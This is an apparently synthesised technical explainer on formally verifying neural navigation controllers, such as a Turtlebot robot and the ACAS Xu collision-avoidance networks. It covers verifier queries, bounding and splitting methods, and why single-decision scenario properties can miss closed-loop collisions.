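# General safety properties for neural navigation controllers, and what a conclusive safety verdict requires

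## Neural navigation controllers and how a property is checked

A neural navigation controller is a neural network that steers a vehicle. At short, regular intervals, it converts the latest measurements, such as distances to nearby obstacles or the position of another aircraft, into a command, such as a left turn. Engineers train the network instead of writing its rules by hand, and nobody can tell from its weights how it will behave in situations that training did not cover. Testing reduces this uncertainty but cannot eliminate it. For ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) judged this insufficient for a neural network version, whose inputs vary continuously, so a fault can lie between any two tested points.

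In formal verification, a program called a verifier tries to prove that a network satisfies a property, or to find an input that violates it. A property requires the network's output to lie in a specified set for every input in a given set. Most of the navigation properties that researchers have checked so far are scenario properties, which each describe one kind of situation, such as an obstacle straight ahead with free space on both sides. A network can satisfy all of them and still steer its vehicle into a wall. A general property would cover every input within the controller's operating conditions, which are the ranges of speed, distance, obstacle behaviour and sensing that the controller was designed for. Engineers would derive the property from what keeps the vehicle safe. Both kinds have the same logical form, and the same programs check them.

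### What goes in and what comes out

*Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) studies the Turtlebot 3, a small wheeled research robot that has to reach a target without a map. Its neural network takes nine numbers as input. Seven are lidar readings, which are distances measured by laser beams spaced 30° apart across the half-circle in front of the robot, up to a range of one metre. The other two are the angle and distance to the target. The network has two hidden layers of 16 neurons and outputs a score for each of three actions: moving forward 5 cm, turning left 30° on the spot, and turning right 30° on the spot. The robot takes the action with the highest score.

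The aircraft networks have a similar structure. ACAS Xu describes an encounter by the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle at which it appears, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It uses two more quantities, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and the previous advisory, to select one of 45 networks. The selected network scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. ACAS Xu chooses the advisory with the lowest score, whereas the robot chooses the action with the highest, so carrying a property over from one system to the other requires reversing the inequality on the scores.

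Other controllers output a continuous command. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe a cruise controller that computes an acceleration from five inputs, including the gap to the car ahead and the relative speed. In a second benchmark, a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons drives a simple car model with one command for speed and one for steering.

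Most of these networks alternate two operations. A neuron first computes a weighted sum z of the values from the layer before, then applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The ReLU is active when z is positive and passes the value on; otherwise it is inactive and returns zero. For a fixed set of active ReLUs, only weighted sums remain, so the whole network is linear. The input space therefore divides into flat-sided pieces on which the scores are linear functions of the inputs, and verification of ReLU networks relies on this structure.

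### The query behind a property

Let N be the network, X the precondition (the set of inputs that the property covers) and Y the set of unsafe outputs, which is everything outside the required output. The verifier receives all three and has to settle one question:

Is there an x in X such that N(x) lies in Y?

To check a property, a verification tool looks for an input x in a set X for which the network's output falls in a set Y of forbidden outputs. Amir and colleagues use the same definition but write the two sets as logical conditions on the input and the output. If no such x exists, the property holds and the tool reports UNSAT, for "unsatisfiable". If one exists, the property is violated, and the tool reports SAT and returns x as a counterexample that engineers can feed to the network themselves. A run that exhausts its time or memory, or ends in an error, is inconclusive. For example,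 Amir and colleagues require the output of a toy network with two inputs to always stay below 7. X is then the set of all inputs, and Y is the set of outputs of 7 or more. The input (0, 2) produces 22, so the property is violated.

For the robot with an obstacle ahead, Y contains the outputs in which the forward score exceeds both turn scores. For the aircraft, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) cites a property under which the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, so Y contains the outputs in which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. For a continuous command, Y is a range of forbidden values.

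It is easy to define Y backwards. Cordeiro and colleagues write the property in terms of safe outputs, as "for every x, if P(x) then Q(N(x))", and the verifier then searches for an x that satisfies P but violates Q. In VNN-LIB, the standard language for such queries, the engineer must negate Q by hand. Each specification in the yearly competition for verifiers also describes a counterexample, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

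*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) mixes the two conventions. It defines a violation as an input in X whose output lies in Y, where Y encodes the unsafe actions. But in its navigation example, where a robot has an obstacle directly ahead, Y contains the outputs in which the larger turn score exceeds the forward score, which are the safe outputs. Taken literally, the example classifies a robot that turns away from the obstacle as unsafe and one that always drives into it as safe. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) supplies the formal semantics that the earlier version of the language lacked, but an engineer can still write the complement of the intended set by mistake.

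The shape of X also matters, because the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, accepts only boxes as input sets, with one interval for each input. Most preconditions are boxes, but a condition such as "the obstacle is closer than the braking distance at the current speed" ties two inputs together and does not describe a box. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to handle such conditions. The engineer picks a box that contains the precondition and checks a weaker rule on it, that every input either lies outside the precondition or produces the required output.

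### Exact search over the linear pieces

One family of verifiers works through the network's linear pieces. The simplest version tries combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. Each combination gives a set of linear inequalities that a standard solver can solve. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is about four billion for the robot's 32 ReLUs and a 91-digit number for the 300 in an ACAS Xu network.

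Reluplex, the algorithm of Katz and colleagues, avoids splitting most ReLUs into active and inactive cases. It extends the simplex method for linear constraints and represents each ReLU by two variables, its input and its output. At first, their values may not match the ReLU function. The program repairs one violated bound or one inconsistent ReLU at a time, and it splits a ReLU only after repairing it five times. It also tightens the bounds on all variables as it runs, and a ReLU whose input can no longer change sign needs no split. In the ACAS Xu experiments, splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest. The property holds if every branch ends in a contradiction. If a branch reaches consistent values for all variables, those values contain a counterexample. Amir and colleagues ran their robot queries on Marabou, a successor of Reluplex, and the queries about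 a single decision usually finished within seconds.

### Bounds and splitting

The other family of methods handles the whole set X at once, without determining which piece each input belongs to. These methods compute an enclosure, a region certain to contain every output that the network can produce from X. If the enclosure does not overlap Y, the property holds. If it lies entirely inside Y, the property is violated. If it only partly overlaps Y, the check is inconclusive, because the overlapping part may consist of outputs that the network never produces.

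The simplest enclosures come from interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper limit through each operation. For example, a controller might have a single input f, the free distance ahead, and two scores, ReLU(f) for forward and ReLU(f + 0.1) for turn. The property requires turn to score higher than forward for every f from 0 to 0.5, so Y contains the outputs in which forward equals or exceeds turn. The property holds because the turn score is always 0.1 higher. However, interval arithmetic gives [0, 0.5] for forward and [0.1, 0.6] for turn, and because these ranges overlap, the check is inconclusive. The intervals allow a forward score of 0.5 together with a turn score of 0.1, although the first requires f = 0.5 and the second requires f = 0.

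Splitting the input repairs this. Cut the range of f into six equal pieces, each 0.083 wide, and repeat the calculation on each:

| Free distance f | Forward score at most | Turn score at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.100 |
| 0.083 to 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.183 |
| 0.167 to 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.267 |
| 0.250 to 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.350 |
| 0.333 to 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.433 |
| 0.417 to 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.517 |

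In every row the lowest possible turn score exceeds the highest possible forward score, and the six pieces together cover X, so the property holds on all of X. Five pieces would not have been enough, because each would be 0.1 wide, equal to the turn score's lead, and the limits would tie. Closer decisions take more pieces to verify this way, and a lead of 0.001 would have required 501.

Tighter enclosures reduce the number of pieces a proof needs. In *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) carry formulas through the network instead of numbers. In the example above, the difference between the scores becomes (f + 0.1) − f = 0.1, and the proof takes one step. Their own example is a drone whose steering angle must not exceed 20 when an intruder's distance x lies in [4, 6] and its approach angle y in [1, 5]. One hidden neuron computes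 2x + 3y, another computes x + y, and the output is the first minus the second. Plain intervals give [0, 22], which is inconclusive. The formulas reduce to x + 2y, which has the range [6, 16], so the property holds.

Splitting also works on the drone, but only along the right input. Halving the range of the approach angle narrows the plain intervals to [2, 20], which is just enough for a proof. Halving the range of the distance leaves an upper limit of 21, which is too high. α,β-CROWN uses a rule of thumb to choose the input. It multiplies the width of each input's range by the absolute value of that input's coefficient in the current linear bound, then splits the input with the largest product. For the drone, the products are 2 for distance and 8 for angle, so the rule selects the angle.

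Formulas stay exact only as long as no ReLU can switch. Where a ReLU's input ranges from a negative l to a positive u, α,β-CROWN bounds the ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line rises from 0 at l to u at u, and the lower line passes through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 that the program can tune. As Li and colleagues describe, the program then works backwards from the quantity that has to be positive, for instance turn minus forward. It replaces each ReLU with its lower line where the ReLU enters with a positive weight and its upper line where the weight is negative. It continues layer by layer until only the inputs remain, which gives a linear function that never exceeds the true quantity anywhere in the box. A short formula gives this function's minimum over the box, and the property is proved if that minimum is positive.

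A complete run has three stages. The program first searches for a counterexample by following the network's gradient from many starting points, because finding one makes the later stages unnecessary. Next, it bounds the network's output over the whole box in a single pass. If those bounds don't prove the property, it splits the box and bounds the parts, tens of thousands at once on a graphics processor, while still searching the smaller boxes for counterexamples. If it reaches the time limit before finding a proof or a counterexample, the result is inconclusive.

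Splitting input ranges suits navigation networks because they have few inputs. Cutting every range in half once produces 32 boxes for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network and 512 for the robot's nine, and the count doubles with each further input. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) reports that splitting becomes drastically less efficient as the number of inputs grows. For camera images or long lidar scans, verifiers therefore often split on ReLUs instead, which is where the two families of methods overlap.

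Wang and colleagues measured an average 200-fold speed-up over Reluplex, an early exact search method, and proved within four hours one property on which Reluplex had timed out after more than five days. α,β-CROWN, which combines bounds with splits on inputs and ReLUs, won the 2025 competition that Kaulen and colleagues report.

### One decision or a whole journey

The analysis so far is open-loop: it considers a single decision, with one input and one output, and needs no model of the vehicle. In operation, each command moves the vehicle, the movement changes the measurements, and the network computes the next command from those. Closed-loop analysis follows the network and the vehicle together over time. It starts from a set of initial states and requires a description of how the vehicle moves, including disturbances.

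Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write one step as

next x = x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + ε)·δ

where x is now the state of the whole system, F its motion without control, u(x) the network's command, B the effect of that command on the state, ε a bounded disturbance and δ the length of the step. Repeating the step gives the sets of states that the vehicle can occupy at each moment. If a verifier encloses each of these sets separately, it loses the connection between one moment and the next, just as plain intervals lost the connection between the two scores. Akinwande and colleagues therefore chain all the steps into one large computation and apply bounds and splitting to the whole of it.

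Closed-loop requirements come in two kinds. Safety means that no possible run enters an unsafe state, and progress means that the vehicle eventually reaches its goal. The benchmarks of Sasaki and colleagues contain both. Their cruise controller must stay safe by keeping the gap to the car ahead above 10 plus 1.4 times its own car's speed for five seconds after the car ahead brakes suddenly. Their car model must make progress by getting from a small starting region to a box around the origin within ten seconds.

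Verification results use the word "safe" in different senses. Akinwande and colleagues call a system "safe" only if every run reaches the goal and avoids the unsafe states. In the narrower sense, a system only has to avoid the unsafe states, so a vehicle can be safe without ever reaching its goal. For example, the two-score controller above chooses turn over forward at every free distance. If the robot turns on the spot, it would rotate forever without hitting a stationary obstacle or getting anywhere.

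The two kinds also differ in the evidence needed to refute them. A finite run can show a collision, but it can show a failure to arrive only if the goal has a deadline or a deterministic controller brings the vehicle back to an earlier state in unchanged surroundings, after which it repeats the same movements forever. For a robot without a map, the progress requirement is hard even to write down, and Amir and colleagues settled for a weaker check, searching for loops in which the robot keeps turning on the spot.

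## Properties written for one scenario

Suppose a verifier proves that a network satisfies every scenario property its engineers wrote. To conclude that the vehicle is safe, the engineers need four premises:

1. The scenarios cover every dangerous situation that the vehicle can meet.
2. The required output in each scenario keeps the vehicle safe.
3. One right decision at a time is enough to keep the vehicle safe over a whole journey.
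4. The verifier gave a conclusive answer for every property.

Any of these can fail. A vehicle can make a defensible choice at every step and still reach a position where every choice leads to a collision, and a verifier can run out of time without proving anything. Coverage and the required output are the easiest to test, because this requires only the written properties and some facts about the vehicle, both of which are documented for the Turtlebot.

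### Six properties for a Turtlebot

Amir and colleagues trained their networks by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts the network to collect as much reward as possible. The reward for each step was three times the distance gained towards the target, minus 0.001 to discourage detours. Reaching the target added 1 and hitting an obstacle subtracted 1. They used three training algorithms, DDQN, Reinforce and PPO, and kept 260 networks from each, all with a success rate of at least 96% in training. Success rate therefore gave no reason to prefer any of the 780 networks to another.

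They then wrote three collision properties and three loop properties. All inputs run from 0 to 1, and for a lidar beam one unit is one metre. A beam cannot read less than 0.135, because the lidar sits in the middle of the robot and the robot's own body takes up that space. The forward-collision property covers every input that meets these conditions:

- the central beam reads between 0.135 and 0.185;
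- the other six beams read at least 0.2;
- the target distance is at least 0.2, and the target angle can have any value.

On these inputs, the forward score must not exceed both turn scores. The 18.5 cm limit is the 13.5 cm of the body plus one 5 cm forward step. The left-collision and right-collision properties differ only in the position of the near obstacle, which lies on the beam 30° to the left or right of the centre.

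The loop properties cover several decisions in a row. In an alternating loop, the robot turns right, then left, and faces the same way as before, so it repeats the two turns forever. In a left cycle or right cycle, it makes twelve 30° turns in the same direction, which also returns it to its original heading. To write these properties, Amir and colleagues had to relate each set of readings to the next without a map of the room, so they made the angle between beams equal to the angle of a turn. After a right turn, six of the seven readings move one beam to the left and one reading is new. The target distance stays the same, and the target angle shifts by 30°. All beams must read at least 0.2 throughout, so the robot always has room to move forward instead.

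The table gives the number of networks, out of 260 for each algorithm, in which the verifier Marabou found a violation:

| Property | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward collision | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| Left collision | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| Right collision | 258 | 252 | 207 |
| Alternating loop | 260 | 145 | 214 |
| Left cycle | 56 | 5 | 26 |
| Right cycle | 56 | 120 | 30 |

In total, 752 of the 780 networks, including all those trained with DDQN, violated at least one collision property. Of the 28 that passed, 26 violated a loop property. Of the remaining two, both trained with PPO, one never moved forward with an obstacle less than 88 cm ahead, while the other moved forward with obstacles as close as about 42 cm. Amir and colleagues also ran flawed networks on a physical robot and saw the collisions and loops that Marabou had predicted.

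The true number of faulty networks may be higher, because Marabou counted a violation only when the forbidden action won by a clear margin. For the collision properties, Amir and colleagues set this margin larger than 75% of the gaps they had measured between the best and second-best scores. The robot takes the highest-scoring action however small its lead, so a network that passed could still drive the robot toward an obstacle when the top scores are close.

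Queries about alternating loops usually took minutes, while those about the twelve-step cycles usually took hours. Only cycle queries reached the 12-hour limit. These timeouts made up 9.6% of all 4,680 queries and about 29% of the cycle queries. The cycle counts in the table are low partly because the queries that timed out gave no answer.

A gradient attack, the kind of search that α,β-CROWN runs first, can look for violations with less computation. Amir and colleagues ran a 40-step attack from the centre of each precondition, with the same margin. It found 1,421 of the 2,126 collision violations that Marabou found, including 88% of those in the Reinforce networks but only 53% of those in the DDQN networks. An attack cannot prove that a property holds, so an engineer who relied on it could not have told the 705 missed violations from sound behaviour.

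### How much a precondition covers

The forward-collision property applies only if all six other beams are clear. If every beam can take any value from 0 to 1, and an obstacle counts as near when its beam reads at most 0.2, then each of the other six beams is clear on 80% of its range. The property therefore covers only 0.8⁶, or about 26%, of the inputs with an obstacle ahead. All three collision properties together cover about 32% of the inputs in which at least one of the three forward beams is near.

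These figures illustrate volume, not probability, and they depend on the scale. If the beams start at 0.135, as on the real robot, the 26% rises to about 63%. Adding beams reduces the share. For example, the Turtlebot in *ROVER* (2025), a study of how a robot behaves over time, has 24 lidar points. A property that required 23 of them to be clear would cover 0.6% of the inputs with an obstacle ahead, or 17% if the beams start at 0.135.

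In a real room, the readings also depend on one another, because most obstacles are wide enough to shorten several beams at once. A network can therefore satisfy all three collision properties on every input and still drive into a wall. For example, a robot may face a flat wall squarely from 22 cm away. No beam reads 18.5 cm or less, so no collision property applies, and the network may move the robot forward to 17 cm. The central beam is now short enough for the forward-collision property, but the beams on either side of it strike the wall at an angle and read 19.6 cm, just under the 20 cm that counts as clear. Again no collision property applies, and the robot hits the wall if the network moves it forward once more.

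Amir and colleagues describe a broader requirement in words, that the robot should not drive at an obstacle while at least one other direction is open. That description covers the robot at 17 cm from the wall. The gap arose in the translation into intervals, which require six clear beams instead of one open direction.

*Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines coverage as the share of relevant inputs that lie inside at least one precondition. The paper studies networks that control video streaming and internet traffic, and it describes hand-written specifications as error-prone and limited to some corner cases. For a vehicle, the relevant inputs are the dangerous ones, and a set of properties can show that the vehicle is safe only if it covers 100% of them. But nobody can calculate this coverage without first defining which inputs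 are dangerous, and a list of scenarios doesn't define them.

A rougher test is to record the inputs when a robot gets into trouble and check whether any precondition contains them. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues, 2023) applies this test to a simulated Turtlebot with 11 beams. Its preconditions are much wider than those of Amir and colleagues. For example, a reading of at most 0.05 straight ahead is enough to forbid moving forward, whatever the other ten beams read. Even so, the unsafe states the robot met in training lay inside fewer than one hand-written precondition on average, so some lay inside none.

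Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli (2023), in *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a larger discrepancy. They trained one controller with penalties for breaking hand-written rules and three others by different methods, then used a verifier to measure how often each broke five such rules. The controller trained with the penalties had the second-lowest violation rate. Despite this, its average collision cost in an arena new to all four controllers was 84.9, while the others scored between 1.8 and 2.4.

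The aircraft networks have a similar but smaller gap. In *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2021) tested a network that satisfied all 15 properties in a standard set for aircraft collision avoidance. They compared its advisories with the correct ones in a dataset of safety-critical encounters and still estimated a collision rate of 0.56%.

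One response is to collect properties from training instead of writing them. In the 2023 study by Marzari and colleagues, after each collision in training, the program draws a small box around the readings just before it and forbids the action that the robot took, then merges similar boxes. The controller trained this way had the lowest collision cost in the new arena, 1.8. Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation*, also build properties around recorded collisions, for a Turtlebot and for a drone boat that monitors water. They use the results to correct the vehicle's commands as it moves. Because the boxes describe sensor readings and not places, they carry over to other rooms and stretches of water. But they still depend on what happened in training, so they may not cover a dangerous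 situation that never came up there.

### When the required output is wrong

The Turtlebot's collision properties require the correct output, at least for stationary obstacles. The robot turns on the spot, and it has room to do so because all the other beams measure 20 cm or more. Turning on the spot would not get it out of the way of a person walking towards it. A correct output is easy to specify because the precondition is narrow. A wider precondition would also admit inputs with obstacles in other places, and a single output may not be correct for all of them.

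Corsi and colleagues chose wide preconditions on purpose, because precise properties require a detailed knowledge of the surroundings that engineers often lack. Their behavioural rules describe generally sensible conduct. For a Turtlebot that moves at constant speed and can only go straight, turn left or turn right, they used three:

- If the target is in front and the robot detects no obstacle, go straight.
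- If there is an obstacle close to the left, never turn left.
- If there is an obstacle close to the right, never turn right.

Now put this robot in a dead end, with obstacles close on both sides and a wall ahead. The rules exclude both turns, so the network can obey them only by going straight. The robot cannot stop, and it hits the wall. Turning may be no better in so tight a space, but the network's obedience to the rules offers no protection. A worked example in the same paper avoids the difficulty by narrowing the precondition again. It concerns a drone with four distance readings, which must prefer left to right if the right-hand reading is at most 0.07 and the other three are all above 0.07. (Corsi and colleagues report a property that holds as SAT, the reverse of the usage in the Turtlebot study.)

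*Curriculum Learning for Safe Mapless Navigation* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) gives five behavioural rules for a Robotnik Kairos, a mobile robot that takes 51 laser readings all around itself. An obstacle counts as near if its reading is below 0.25.

| Where an obstacle is near | What the robot must do |
|---|---|
| Left | Go straight or turn right |
| Right | Go straight or turn left |
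| Left and in front | Turn right |
| Right and in front | Turn left |
| Left and right | Go straight |

The rule for an obstacle on the left places no limit on the readings in front. If the readings on the left are 0.2 and a pillar stands at 0.1 straight ahead, a network that drives into the pillar still obeys this rule. It breaks the rule for obstacles both on the left and in front, so an engineer who checks all five rules will catch the fault.

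Even the full set of rules is inconsistent when obstacles are near on the left, on the right and in front. As worded, the last three rules then require the robot to turn right, turn left and go straight at once. No network can satisfy all three, and one that satisfies the rule for obstacles on both sides drives the robot into the obstacle ahead.

The same rules are too narrow in another way. The formal version of the rule for the left applies only when ten neighbouring readings are all below 0.25. If the readings are evenly spaced, the obstacle has to fill an arc of about 70°, so a thin post on the left does not trigger the rule.

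Prohibitions are easier to get right than instructions. Marchesini and colleagues use the rule "do not go forward" when an obstacle is close in front. This rule remains sensible whatever is to the sides. They add matching prohibitions for left and right turns, so obstacles on all three sides rule out all three movements. In their experiments, the robot's unsafe states more often met the preconditions of several rules at once as training went on, and in some situations it had to avoid more than one action.

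A required output can also be too strict. The left-collision property covers cases where a small obstacle is 18.5 cm away on the beam 30° to the left. After one forward step, the obstacle is 14.4 cm from the robot's centre, still outside the body, which extends 13.5 cm. Amir and colleagues state that a robot that violates the property collides in at most two steps, but for this obstacle that is true only if the second step is also forward. The property treats this violation the same as one in which the robot hits a wall immediately. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (2025) raises the same objection to dividing outputs only into safe and unsafe, because some forbidden actions may be only marginally unsafe while others carry severe risks.

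### What scenario properties are good for

A proof that a property holds is weaker when the property's precondition covers few inputs. But a single input that breaks the property still reveals a fault in the network, provided the required output is right. The 752 Turtlebot networks had all looked nearly perfect in training, yet queries that took a few seconds each found faults in them.

Reinforcement learning tends to miss faults that appear only in rare worst cases, because the network seldom encounters them in training. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025), for example, describes a highway simulator in which the cars in front very rarely brake. A verifier can find such cases even if they never come up in training.

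Scenario properties and behavioural rules can also rank networks that perform equally well in training. Corsi and colleagues used two rules against turning towards a close intruder to compare six aircraft networks that had all earned the maximum reward. The network that broke the rules on about half of the inputs they cover had an estimated collision rate of 14.21%, while the network that broke them on about 5% had a rate of 0.72%, close to that of the network that satisfied all 15 standard properties. Small differences in violations are a less reliable guide. In the 2022 study by Marzari and colleagues, the best of three training methods had both the fewest rule violations and the fewest collisions, but of the other two, the method with fewer violations had more collisions.

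Single-decision checks are quick enough for engineers to repeat throughout training. Amir and colleagues saved each training run at five stages and used the slower cycle properties to see whether further training could undo good behaviour. In 21 cases, a DDQN network lost a cycle property that an earlier version had satisfied. This happened once with PPO, a difference that success rates alone would not have revealed.

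Other researchers use the verdicts after training, while the vehicle is running. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) divides the inputs into regions where a verifier has proved the property and regions where the network may break it. A shield, a program that overrides dangerous commands, then has to intervene only in the unproved regions.

In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues rate checks of single decisions as the most mature tools for verifying networks trained by reinforcement learning, but note that such checks cannot account for long-term effects. For a verdict about collisions, the property has to come from an analysis of how the vehicles move. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* uses such a property for two cars on a highway. A proof that the network satisfies it would guarantee that the cars never crash, however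 long the trip.

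## Correct single decisions that still lead to a collision

A vehicle can crash even if each of its decisions looks right on its own. An early prototype of ACAS Xu is a well-documented example. In 2017, its networks passed most of the checks that Katz and colleagues ran on single decisions. In 2022, two other researchers examined whole encounters and found that the same networks can steer a drone into a near collision, even with perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight.

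### The prototype and its ten properties

The designers of ACAS Xu calculated a score for each advisory in each situation and stored the scores in a table. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), the full table takes hundreds of gigabytes, and even a version thinned about 180-fold exceeds 2 GB. A current flight management computer has 512 MB of memory. The prototype therefore replaces the thinned table with 45 networks that need less than 3 MB.

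The networks cover distances of up to 60,760 ft (ten nautical miles), drone speeds of 100 to 1,200 ft/s and intruder speeds of up to 1,200 ft/s. The designers chose nine values between 0 and 100 seconds for τ, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each value has five networks, one for each previous advisory. At equal altitudes τ is always 0, so only five networks are used. The system issues a new advisory every second. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5° per second and a strong turn by 3°, while "clear of conflict" requires no turn.

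Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on many networks and some on only one:

| | Situation | Required output | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder at least 55,948 ft away and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | Holds on 41 networks, inconclusive on 4 |
| 2 | Same as property 1 | "Clear of conflict" does not score worst | Holds on 1, violated on 35 |
| 3 | Intruder 1,500–1,800 ft ahead, approaching | A turn | Holds on all 42 tested |
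| 4 | Intruder 1,500–1,800 ft ahead, flying away more slowly than the drone | A turn | Holds on all 42 tested |
| 5 | Intruder 250–400 ft away, approaching from the left | Strong right | Holds on 1 |
| 6 | Intruder at least 12,000 ft away and not ahead | Clear of conflict | Holds on 1 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | Inconclusive on 1 |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | Clear of conflict or weak left | Violated on 1 |
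| 9 | Intruder 2,000–7,000 ft away, previous advisory weak right | Strong left | Holds on 1 |
| 10 | Intruder at least 36,000 ft away | Clear of conflict | Holds on 1 |

They accepted the violations of property 2 because the networks tend strongly to repeat the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The violation of property 8 was a genuine error in which the network disagreed with the table, and they wanted to remove it by retraining.

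These results establish little about collisions, as the exact input ranges show. In aviation, two aircraft have a near mid-air collision (below, a collision) when they are less than 500 ft apart horizontally and have lost vertical separation. In property 3, the aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 ft/s from at most 1,800 ft. At equal altitudes they are within 500 ft in less than 0.7 seconds. Even a strong turn moves the drone only about 14 ft sideways in that time, so the required turn comes too late to prevent the collision. Property 5 covers distances of 250 to 400 ft at equal altitude, where the collision has already happened.

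*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) calls such properties sanity checks. These properties are still a standard test for verifiers. Reluplex took more than four days on property 1 alone, whereas *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) allows 116 seconds for each of 186 combinations of network and property.

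### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, started from collisions and worked backwards in time. They assumed favorable conditions, in which the sensors are perfect, the drone follows every advisory immediately and exactly, both aircraft fly at constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. A collision under these conditions cannot be due to sensor noise or a slow pilot.

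They also modified the controller. Before a network runs, their program rounds the positions, speeds and heading to a grid, so all states in one grid cell produce the same advisory. The program can then learn what the network does in a cell by running it once, with no need to bound its output. The search has five steps:

1. Divide the collision states into cells. Only relative positions and headings matter, so the intruder can always sit at the origin and fly east. The first grid had 4 positions, 11 drone speeds, 12 intruder speeds and 240 headings, with 5 previous advisories and 2 altitude cases (equal or converging). Multiplied together, these make 1,267,200 cells.
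2. Undo one second of flight. Each cell includes the advisory that the drone was following, which fixes its turn rate. At a fixed turn rate the motion is linear in the positions and velocities, so a single matrix gives the exact set of states one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on these earlier states, rounded to the grid. Keep a state if the network commands the turn that the program has just undone. Otherwise drop it, because the drone would have flown elsewhere.
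4. Repeat with the states that are left. If none are left, no encounter can end in this cell. If one of them lies more than 60,760 ft from the intruder, where encounters begin, the program has found a complete run from a valid start to a collision.
5. Replay that start on the original networks, without rounding. If they avoid the collision, halve one of the grid widths and search again.

A forward search would have to follow every possible encounter, though nearly all of them are harmless. The backward search follows only states that lead to a collision, and it continues without a time limit until it reaches a valid start or runs out of earlier states. Bak and Tran proved that repeated refinement ends in either a proof that the rounded system is safe or a real collision in the original.

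### Runs that end in a collision

The search needed only the first grid and usually took less than a minute to find a run in which the original, unrounded networks also led to a collision.

In one run, the drone flies at 140 ft/s and an intruder crosses from the left at 1,113 ft/s. The network commands a right turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, and only right turns after that. After 56 seconds the aircraft are 309 ft apart. The intruder is on the drone's left until the last two seconds, so the advisories follow the rule behind property 5, which is to turn right if an intruder approaches from the left. But the long right turn puts the drone on nearly the same course as the intruder, which is faster and catches up from behind.

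The drone had enough time to avoid the collision without the longer sensor range that Bak and Tran suggest so that the turn can start earlier. If it had started a steady weak left turn at the same moment, it would have passed behind the intruder with about 2,700 ft to spare. No rule about a single moment, such as "turn when an intruder approaches", can distinguish these two turns, because the difference only appears most of a minute later.

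In another run, the intruder comes from behind at 1,100 ft/s while the drone flies at 114 ft/s. On their initial courses, they would pass more than 4,200 ft apart. But the network commands a weak right turn and keeps the drone turning right, back into the intruder's path, until they are only 254 ft apart. None of the ten properties applies at any point in either run, so a network could satisfy them all and still behave this way.

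Designers usually judge such systems by comparing the number of collisions in simulation with and without the system. The second run also shows a weakness in this measure. Bak and Tran point out that a system can do well on it and still cause collisions that would not have happened otherwise.

A third run lasts 159 seconds and has a much slower intruder, at 390 ft/s. Late in the run the intruder is directly behind the drone, and its angle passes from −180° to 180°. These are the same direction but opposite ends of the network's input range. At that moment the advisory switches from weak left to strong right. Bak and Tran think the jump in the input probably caused the collision.

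### What random simulation misses

Bak and Tran also simulated 100 batches of random encounters for each altitude case. Each batch had 1.5 million encounters, the same number as in the earlier certification work. At equal altitudes, a batch contained 17.07 collisions on average, or about one in 88,000 encounters. At converging altitudes, the average was 0.07, or seven collisions in 150 million encounters. At least 93 of those 100 batches therefore contained no collisions, so an engineer who ran only one batch would probably have seen no fault.

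The simulations also found only one type of collision. At equal altitudes, the drone in the unsafe encounters was slow, at 133 ft/s on average, and the intruder fast, at 998 ft/s. (Bak and Tran's text says the opposite, but their figures are clear.) The table compares the most extreme speeds that each method found:

| | 150 million simulations | Backward search |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest intruder, equal altitudes | 928 ft/s | 390 ft/s |
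| Fastest drone, equal altitudes | 452 ft/s | 882 ft/s |
| Fastest drone, converging altitudes | 343 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

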